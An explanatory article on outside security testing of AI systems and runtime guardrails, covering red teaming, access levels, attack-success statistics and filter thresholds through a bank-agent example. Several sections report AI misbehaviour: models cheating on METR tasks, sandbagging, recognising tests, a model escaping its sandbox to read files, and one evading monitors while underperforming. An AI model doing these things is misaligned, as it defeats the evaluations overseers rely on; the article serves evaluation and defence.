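# Third-party security testing and external security layers for deployed AI models

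## What outside testing and external security layers are

Third-party testing of AI means people outside a company look for faults in the models it builds or uses. An external security layer, or guardrail, is separate software around a model that inspects its inputs, outputs or actions while it runs and can block them. Companies use both because nobody can tell from a language model's code how it will behave with millions of users, and because buyers, insurers and regulators have reason not to rely on what a company says about its own product.

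An AI product usually involves two companies, a developer that trains the model and a deployer that puts it to use. For example, a bank might buy access to a language model and build a customer-service agent that reads incoming emails, looks up accounts and writes replies. The bank is the deployer, and it supplies everything except the model, including the instructions, the connection to the account database and any filters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), distinguishes the model from the system, which is the whole product around it. The same weakness can look quite different in the two. For instance, a model that makes up historical facts may make up a refund policy when it is used in a customer-service chatbot.

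### What can go wrong at the bank

A safeguard is any protection against misuse or failure, wherever it is in the system. The developer has normally trained the model to refuse some requests, which is one safeguard, and a filter that the bank adds later is another. Safeguards can fail, and some faults have nothing to do with attackers.

| Failure | What happens at the bank | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
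| Jailbreak: an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent | A customer gets the agent to give advice on hiding stolen money | The developer or an outside tester, before release; a guardrail, at the time |
| Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes | A stranger's email steers the agent, which now works for the stranger | An outside tester who attacks the bank's whole system; a guardrail on incoming mail |
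| Data leak | A reply to one customer contains another customer's balance | The customer who receives it; a guardrail on replies |
| Unauthorised action | The agent opens accounts that have nothing to do with the enquiry | The bank, if somebody reads the logs; a guardrail on account look-ups |
| Plain error | The agent invents a refund policy | A user who knows the real policy; the bank, once complaints arrive |

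None of the parties in the right-hand column sees everything. The developer knows the model well but has probably never seen the bank's account system. The bank has the logs but may lack the staff to read them. Users see only their own conversations, and a user who has jailbroken the agent will not report it.

Prompt injection is the least familiar of these failures, and the one where the bank's own design choices matter most. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Nothing inside the model marks one part as instructions and the other as material to read. Engineers cured SQL injection, a similar-looking weakness in databases, by making the database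 always treat outside input as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that no such cure will ever exist for language models, so deployers should reduce the risk and limit the damage. One simple rule is that an agent should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. Under that rule, the bank's agent could not open customers' accounts while reading a stranger's email, so it could not do a good part of what the bank wanted it for.

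### Who does the testing

A common way to sort testers is by their independence from the company under test. First-party testers are the company's own staff. Second-party testers are outsiders the company chooses and signs a contract with. Third-party testers have no such contract and set their own questions. For the bank's model, the three types might be the developer's safety team, a security firm the developer hires, and a university researcher who probes the model through the bank's chat window without asking permission.

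In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel place first-, second- and third-party testers on a spectrum with grey areas. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, falls in one of those grey areas. In the conference talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre classes it as a second party, along with OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. Longpre also argues that companies need all three kinds of tester, because their own staff have expertise and deep access, while the public includes doctors, lawyers and speakers of languages that nobody on the internal team knows.

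Other sources define these parties differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on audits under EU law, reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an older convention in which a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, and scrutiny by journalists and academics does not count as an audit. Under *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, the second party is generally the purchaser or user, so the bank would be the second party when it tests the model before buying.

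Industry uses the term "third party" most loosely. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, counts people whom a developer brings in for extra capacity in busy periods as third-party assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also applies the term to assessors under contract. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and the compensation never depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish. Under Longpre's scheme, these assessors would be second parties.

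The term "third-party tester" is now usually used loosely, to mean any person or organization outside the developer and the deployer that tests a model or the system around it, with or without a contract. A bank that hears its supplier's model has passed third-party testing therefore still has to find out who chose the tester and who could have blocked the report.

### What each kind of test can conclude

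An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, typically a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluations test into three types: that a model has some capability, that its safeguards hold against some attack, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Any such claim depends on the test's set-up. Testers run the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and a poor harness can hide an ability that the model has. Elicitation is the tester's effort to bring out the strongest performance or the worst failure a system can produce. OpenAI recommends reporting the result as a lower bound if scores are still rising when the tester's budget runs out.

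How much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, proves depends on how rare the harm is. If the bank's agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 test conversations and a failure rate of one in 100, that chance is about 4 in 100,000, so a clean result is very good evidence that the true rate is lower. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the same test finds no failures about 90% of the time, so the bank learns almost nothing from a clean result. At that rate, if the agent handles a million conversations a month, the bank should expect about 100 failures a month.

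*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives how rare a harm can be before a red-team evaluation can no longer certify its absence. This threshold falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so certifying the absence of a harm that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many trials. Kaur checked eight evaluation suites against the threshold and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

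Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on the whole system, beyond benchmarks of the model alone. At the bank, the testers would attack the agent with its mailbox and its account access. If they get in, they have shown that a hole exists. If they fail, the bank learns much less, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea. The testers may also report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test, which depends heavily on which attacks they chose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming, and a concern that some of it is done more for show than to reduce risk.

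An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for the leading AI developers. Auditors would verify specific claims, for example by checking that a developer ran the tests it describes, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices. Many of the claims to check appear in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The paper compares the system card to the financial statements that an accountant audits.

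An auditor can conclude, with more or less confidence depending on their access, that a company does what it says or what the standard demands. That conclusion means little if the company claims little or the standard is weak. The proposal also leaves out companies that just deploy other people's models, though Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company like the bank would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. Some reformers want independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would be licensed private bodies, to check AI companies against set requirements. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed legislation for them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

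A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults. According to Longpre, Google paid out $12 million in one year for faults in its software. A valid report proves that one fault exists, but a lack of reports is very weak evidence that there are none, since perhaps nobody looked or the rules excluded what they found. Longpre and Appel note that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. A customer who catches a bank's AI agent giving cruel advice to someone in debt might earn nothing for reporting it.

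### Testing at one moment, protection at every use

An evaluation, red-team exercise or audit finds faults in a system as it was at the time of testing. Afterwards, developers adjust their models, deployers rewrite their instructions, and customers find new uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A bug bounty stays open, but it also produces reports of faults that somebody has to act on.

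A guardrail, by contrast, acts on every message. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 such systems, lists input filters, output filters, and detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The bank could run an input filter on each email before the agent reads it, and an output filter on each reply before the customer sees it. Some of these filters are small models trained for the purpose, and others are general language models instructed to act as judges. A guardrail can also be a rule in ordinary code, such as one that lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's account. David C trusts fixed rules like this more than attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

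A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful inputs, outputs or actions that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The bank needs to know both, because even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms when nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 harmless messages and 50 harmful ones a day, and its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 47 or 48 of the harmful messages and 1,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one in twenty of its alarms is genuine.

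A guardrail also doesn't fix the underlying fault. If a red team shows that the agent leaks balances, the bank can fix the leak by changing how the agent accesses the account database. An output filter stops only the leaks it recognises. The filter has faults of its own, so the bank has reason to have outsiders attack the agent with its guardrails switched on.

### Where the practices come from

AI red teaming draws most on penetration testing, in which a company permits skilled people to break into its computers. Penetration testing began in the 1960s, when many users first shared one machine over communication lines and American defence officials started to worry about intruders. By the 1970s government and industry were sponsoring "tiger teams" to attack their own systems, and the teams nearly always got in. Today's penetration testers rank their findings by severity and suggest repairs.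 Although a break-in shows that a defence is weak, a failed attempt does not show that it is strong, a limit that penetration testers have long faced and AI red teams now share.

Audit comes from finance. Brundage and colleagues trace its modern form to 19th-century flows of capital across borders, notably into American railroads. The US tightened its rules with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. AI auditors can expect to inherit what accountants call the "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors offer only reasonable assurance.

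Guardrails developed from content moderation, the screening of text for hate, threats, sexual material and similar content. Waibl and colleagues trace this development from moderation services that software companies could use to Llama Guard (2023), the standard early example of a model trained to screen another model's inputs and outputs. Prompt injection detectors are newer, as the term dates only from 2022.

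### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone in the field objects to outside testing or to guardrails as such. The quarrels are about how much weight they can bear, and who should control them:

- Do outside testers find failures that the developer's own staff missed, and do developers then fix them?
- Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use? Evaluators who spoke to NPR were divided on how much their results show, and some worry that models increasingly recognise when they are under test.
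- How much protection does a separate guardrail add to the safeguards that a model already has, and at what cost in false alarms?
- Can testers be independent of a developer that decides how much access and time they get, and that may also pay them?
- Should the law require outside checks, and if so, should the checkers be government agencies, private auditors or IVOs?

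## How an outside test is carried out

Most outside tests of an AI model go through the same stages. The tester and the company agree on what to test and what sort of attacker to imagine, and the company gives the tester some access for a limited time. The tester works out how to get the most out of the model, attempts the attacks, scores the results and writes a report. The company then fixes the problems it chooses to, and someone should test again. Disagreements about what a result means usually stem from a choice made at one of these stages.

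### The testers

Nine outside bodies tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, according to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Two were government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both tested what the model could do in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attacked its safeguards. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, gives one reason for governments to do this work, which is that they can bring in national-security information that other testers don't have.

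Research groups tend to specialise in one kind of danger. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests for biological risks. METR, also a nonprofit, gives models tasks that mostly involve software and estimates how long a task they can finish on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception. Its *Scheming research* lists 2026 assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark that covered sabotage, attempts to escape oversight and awareness of being tested.

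Most commercial testing firms come from computer security. Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when it tested GPT-5, keeps its own sets of hacking challenges and runs new models through them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's new model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Gray Swan runs public contests in which anyone can try to break a model, and HackerOne hosts bug bounties.

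A bank that wants its customer-service agent tested would normally go to a commercial firm. UK AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, so a bank's chatbot falls outside its work unless it runs on a new model.

### Scope and the assumed attacker

Before the attacks begin, the tester has to define a successful attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, recommend writing down a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. For the bank, success might mean a reply that contains another customer's data. The goals might be theft and fraud, and the attacker might be a stranger with an email account and one afternoon to work. An attack by a criminal gang with its own software and three months to work is a different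 test, and the agent will probably do worse in it.

UK AISI tries to match its prompts to the kind of person who might misuse the model. To test for misuse by inexperienced criminals, for example, it can take prompts from recordings of inexperienced people using AI. It also preregisters its tests, writing down its methods and scoring rules and drafting the report before it gets the model. This saves time later and makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the results.

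The scope should also specify what the model may access during the test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Even when everyone agrees on the plan, a model can reach outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a tester runs it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an outside tester had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it.

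### Access and time

Outside testers can have very different kinds of access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what a tester can do to the model, what the company tells the tester about it, and how long the tester gets. It defines black-box access as only being able to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives full access to the model's internals. The paper combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which the table compares with testing through the public product.

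| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | The released model, with its filters on and limits on use | That a fault exists in the product as sold. A low score says little about what the model could do without its filters |
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning and a switch for the filters; basic facts about training and safeguards; at least 20 working days | Basic assurance, and that the obvious weaknesses are or aren't there |
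| AL2 | All of AL1, plus retraining on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' verdicts, and details of the developer's own tests | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards hold up under pressure |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internals, the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 working days | The most accurate assessment of risk, and whether the developer's published results are right |

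UK AISI says a good evaluation needs a version of the model without refusal training, often called "helpful-only". If an ordinary model declines to explain how to make a toxin, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to or was trained to refuse. The difference matters because a criminal with a good jailbreak could get past the refusal.

Giving a tester more of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Even a tester who has read all of the training data would find a backdoor very hard to detect from the model's outputs alone. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so access to model internals is of little help to a tester who has only three days.

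Charnock and colleagues found no public evidence that any outside tester had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model by January 2026. For GPT-5, the deepest access OpenAI gave any outside tester was to a helpful-only version, and the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. Developers often allow less time. Neither the EU's code of practice for AI developers nor AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, specifies which kind of access each test needs.

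### Looking for a planted flaw

Testers with more access to a model should find more of its flaws. The best way to check this is to plant a flaw and have people who don't know what it is look for it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model it had secretly trained to chase high scores from the systems that rate AI answers. Three of four teams worked out the hidden objective. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one limited to querying the model, without access to its internals or training data. This result fits the theory, but a single team's failure could also come down to skill or luck.

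In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave the same testers two levels of access to a set of models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a team of three or four people had to identify them. In 160 hours of combined work, with some access to the models' internals but no permission to retrain them, the team classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. After another 80 hours with permission to retrain, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average.

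Retraining restored both sandbagging models to full performance, so a tester who retrains a model may get a true score without learning that it was sandbagging. But retraining was a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the other models too. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the people who prepared the models were trying hard to fool the testers.

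In a larger experiment, however, tools for looking inside a model helped less than tools for prompting it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model many times with different tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 52% to 58% with tools that had a second AI model write many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model raised success from about 40% to 47% on average on the easier models, but slightly lowered it compared with chat alone on the models trained hardest not to confess.

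How much access to internals helps depends on the tester's skill. The investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. It also got ten guesses per run, so even these modest success rates overstate its ability. A skilled human team might do much more with the same tools, as the three successful teams in Anthropic's experiment did.

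### Getting the most out of the model

Once testers have the model, they try to draw out its full capabilities, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's methods include rewriting prompts, retraining the model for the task and building software around it that supplies tools and lets it try again. The token budget matters as much as any of these methods. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop the model when it has used its allowance.

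UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows how much the token budget can affect results. The institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could do the same by spending more money, without any special skill.

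Testing with a low token budget underestimates models most on the longest tasks. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On a set of narrower hacking tasks, the institute estimated that the best models could complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. A company that sees only the lower figure will badly underestimate its risk. Extra tokens help mainly where the model can check its own work, as in hacking or programming. On a set of health questions, the models stopped improving within their usual budgets.

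UK AISI caps the token budget at 2.5 million for some comparisons, because without a cap the newest models succeed so often that their limits can't be measured, and because a cap makes it easier to compare models on equal terms. A capped score can show which of two models is stronger, but it's a poor guide to the most that either could do.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If a tester tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from the government institutes of nine countries and the EU, tells testers to tune their methods on one set of questions and report results on another set they haven't looked at. It calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

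### Making the attempts

In 2024, UK AISI described a three-tier pilot scheme. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. If they find something worrying, people look at the transcripts and work on new attacks by hand. If concerns remain, experts spend several weeks on the model, and the institute may run a trial to see whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help than with a search engine.

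Experts can follow a hunch and recognize a dangerous answer. UK AISI has them either work through the steps of a set scenario or start from a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go. But experts are slow and expensive, and they usually try each scenario only once, so their work is useful for finding examples of failure but poorly suited to estimating how often failures occur.

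Software can make far more attempts than a team of experts could. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used an automated attack tool to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, with hundreds of thousands of attempts. But an automated tool tries only the families of attack that someone built into it, and this one had four.

Public contests and bug bounties bring in people whom testers would not have thought to hire. However, a bounty gives no success rate, because participants don't report failed attempts. Forty valid reports might come from a hundred attempts or a million. These methods make up for gaps in one another. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic lists outside red teaming, tests against attackers who adapt to the defences, and a live bug bounty as separate items.

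### Deciding what counts as a success

With hundreds of thousands of attempts, people can't read every answer, so testers have another language model act as judge. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose an attack really succeeds at a rate *a*, the judge recognises a share *d* of the true successes, and it wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

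*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

In one example, attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. A reader would wrongly conclude that one model is clearly safer.

The problem is worse when few attacks succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the failures, the measured rate is about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the reported successes are false. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, three judge models voted on every apparent success. This removes many false successes, but it can't recover a real one that the first check missed. The International Network's guide recommends comparing the judge with human scorers on a representative sample, which catches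 both kinds of mistake.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that a well-known jailbreak study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, seven were borderline, and two were fine. In 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a researcher said they had broken through the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. Agreeing on a success criterion in advance would settle many of these disputes.

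### One attempt or many

An attack success rate can answer two quite different questions. The rate for one attempt is the share of harmful requests that succeed when the tester tries each of them once. The rate for repeated attempts is the share that succeed at least once in *K* tries. If a request has a probability *p* of succeeding each time, and the tries are independent, then the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

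1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. A paper had reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for an older one, but it counted the best of 392 answers to each request for the new method and only one answer for the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried a set of harmful requests on Llama 2, an older model from Meta, without a jailbreak. When they sent each request 50 times, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

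Two models with the same average compliance rate on a single attempt can have very different rates after many attempts. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of complying with any harmful request each time it is tried, while another always complies with 1% of harmful requests and never with the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would have answers to about 63% of the requests from the first model and still only 1% from the second.

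A deployer should ask its tester for the attack success rate over as many attempts as an attacker will get. A stranger can send the bank a hundred emails, so the bank needs the rate over a hundred attempts. If the bank blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the rate over three is more relevant, although the stranger could get more attempts by opening another account.

### The rule of three

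Statisticians have a shortcut, called the rule of three, for how high a failure rate a clean result still allows: after *n* runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. It follows from the chance of a clean result, (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which a clean result would happen just 5% of the time. So the calculation sets

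(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure (0.99^300). A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. A tester needs 30,000 clean runs to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000.

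Even this is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the tester wrote 30 emails and ran each of them ten times, the 300 runs cover only 30 emails, and as many as a tenth of all possible emails could still make the agent fail. The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses one in five, the limit for 300 runs rises from 1% to 1.25%. Above all, the rule estimates a limit for typical use, but attackers look for the inputs that make the agent fail.

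### Cheating and test awareness

Scores can also be wrong for five reasons that OpenAI listed in May 2026. A model may have seen the questions during training, or it may refuse tasks it could have done. Some tasks are broken, with a missing file or a wrong answer key. The other two problems, cheating and deliberate underperformance, are getting harder to deal with as models improve.

Models cheat in tests by taking shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer file. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were cheats, and when METR removed them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

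The test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 went much worse. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting the cheats as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a solid measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on the general trend and on other scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

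A model may also change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it had a motive. The testers led the model to believe that a high score might get it retrained or keep it from release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples with this set-up, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the samples without the motive. The scores alone therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 had no inclination to sandbag or held back from doing so because it suspected a test.

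Reading the model's reasoning is the main way to catch this, and it may be getting less reliable. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating thoughts in writing. The International Network's guide adds that a model that never mentions being in a test may still have noticed. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

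### Report, fix and retest

A report is of little use if readers can't tell what the tester did. OpenAI says it should describe the claim under test, the exact model and safeguards, the harness, the budget, and the checks for cheating and test awareness. The International Network's guide also recommends keeping complete logs, including the judge's, so that others can rescore the answers. Either the tester or the developer may write the published account. METR wrote its own on GPT-5.6 Sol, subject to OpenAI's approval, while Google's staff wrote up the outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

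Some testers start before the model is finished, which leaves time to fix problems. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 as well as release candidates. Anthropic had outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 send summaries of their first findings, then tried to reproduce those findings on both the early and final versions. However, a model tested early may differ from the one customers get.

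A proper retest needs three sets of inputs. The original attacks show whether the fix works on the reported cases. New attacks of the same kind show whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the model to recognise the reported examples. Harmless requests show whether the model has started refusing legitimate users.

Later changes can also make a retest necessary. UK AISI lists major updates to the model, new tools such as web search, and outsiders finding new ways around its safeguards among the occasions for one. By that standard, the bank should have its testers retest the agent before letting it move money.

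## How a runtime guardrail works and why firms buy a separate one

An attack that testers never thought of may come soon after they clear the bank's agent to move money, and a guardrail may still stop it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer emails to say that a hotel charged her card twice, and asks for £180 back. With a full set of checks in place, the request goes through these steps:

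1. The guardrail reads the email before the model does. It looks for jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and for personal data that the bank doesn't want to send to the model's developer.
2. The agent fetches the bank's refund policy and opens the receipt that the customer attached. The guardrail checks these too, since a receipt can carry a prompt injection as easily as an email can.
3. The model reads all of this and proposes an action, which is to look up the customer's recent payments. Before the bank's systems run it, the guardrail checks that the agent may use this tool and that the account belongs to the person who wrote.
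4. The guardrail checks the result of the look-up on its way back to the model. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every further action, including the refund.
5. The model writes a reply, and the guardrail checks it for other customers' data, unfamiliar links and promises that the bank doesn't make.
6. The bank's software logs every verdict.

Few products run all of these checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for its guardrail software, lists checks on inputs, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and outputs. It says input and output checks are the most common.

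The security company Check Point sells a guardrail that it acquired with the start-up Lakera. For chatbots, Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends a single check after the model has answered and before anyone sees the answer, because the whole exchange gives the detector the most context. An agent may already have sent money by then, so for agents the guide recommends a check at every step. Documents that rarely change, such as a bank's refund policy, need a check only when the bank uploads them.

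The guardrail usually just returns a verdict, and the bank's own software decides what to do with it. The software can block the message, mask the sensitive part, ask the customer to confirm, pass the case to a member of staff, or only log it. Check Point advises against letting a suspected attacker know that the system has spotted an attack.

Passing cases to a person works only when there are few of them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) warns that frequent requests for approval wear people down until they approve risky actions blindly. The logs can reveal attacks that no single check would catch, such as a theft spread over twenty harmless-looking steps, but only if a person or a program examines them. All six open-source agents that Kim and colleagues studied kept logs, but none searched them automatically for suspicious patterns.

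### Rules, small classifiers and large judges

A rule in ordinary code, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, is fast and gives the same answer every time. If the bank's rule allows refunds only to the card that paid, no wording in an email can get around it. However, people have to write each rule, and rules can't cover threats that nobody anticipated.

A small classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text can handle wordings that no rule covers, but it judges the text and may miss what matters about an action. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a checker for agents' actions, gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. The verdict of Llama Guard, the early screening model, would depend on the text around the command, even though the deletion is irreversible regardless.

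Kim and colleagues find that large general-purpose models used as judges generally defend better than small classifiers and adapt better to new cases, but are slower and more expensive. Because a judge is also a language model reading the attacker's text, it has the same weakness to prompt injection as the model it protects.

Commercial products mix these methods. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* describes detectors that combine machine learning, language models and rules. Customers can also write their own rules in plain language, which an AI assistant turns into filters.

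### Setting the threshold

A classifier typically produces a score for how likely a message is to be an attack, and the bank sets the threshold above which the guardrail flags the message. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. Check Point's *Policies* lists four settings. L1, "Lenient", gives very few false alarms, if any, while L4, "Paranoid", misses very few attacks, if any, but gives more false alarms. L4 is the default, and Check Point warns customers to configure their own policies if they want to avoid a high rate of false alarms.

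The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a message has a probability *p* of being an attack, a missed attack costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. Flagging the message is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm costs the bank £5 of staff time and a missed attack on the refund agent costs £5,000, the bank should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. For a chatbot that only gives out opening hours, a missed attack might cost £50, which raises the threshold to about 9%. Using these thresholds assumes that the detector's score is a true probability, which the bank would have to check. Check Point's levels measure only the detector's confidence, so the bank has to account for the harm an attack would do by giving the refund agent a stricter policy than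 the chatbot.

Check Point suggests first running the guardrail in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything. It estimates that tuning needs about 6,000 representative examples. That should be enough to measure false alarms, since a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 30 of them. But if one request in 1,000 is hostile, the sample will contain only about six attacks, so the bank will learn very little about how many the guardrail misses.

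### What 98% and 0.5% would mean for the bank

When Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera in 2025, it claimed the product had a detection rate above 98%, a false-positive rate below 0.5% and a delay of under 50 milliseconds, according to IT-Online. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* also attributed these figures to the company. In the announcement, Check Point didn't specify which attacks or detection threshold the figures were based on. The threshold matters because a vendor could get a high detection rate at a strict setting and a low false-positive rate at a lenient one.

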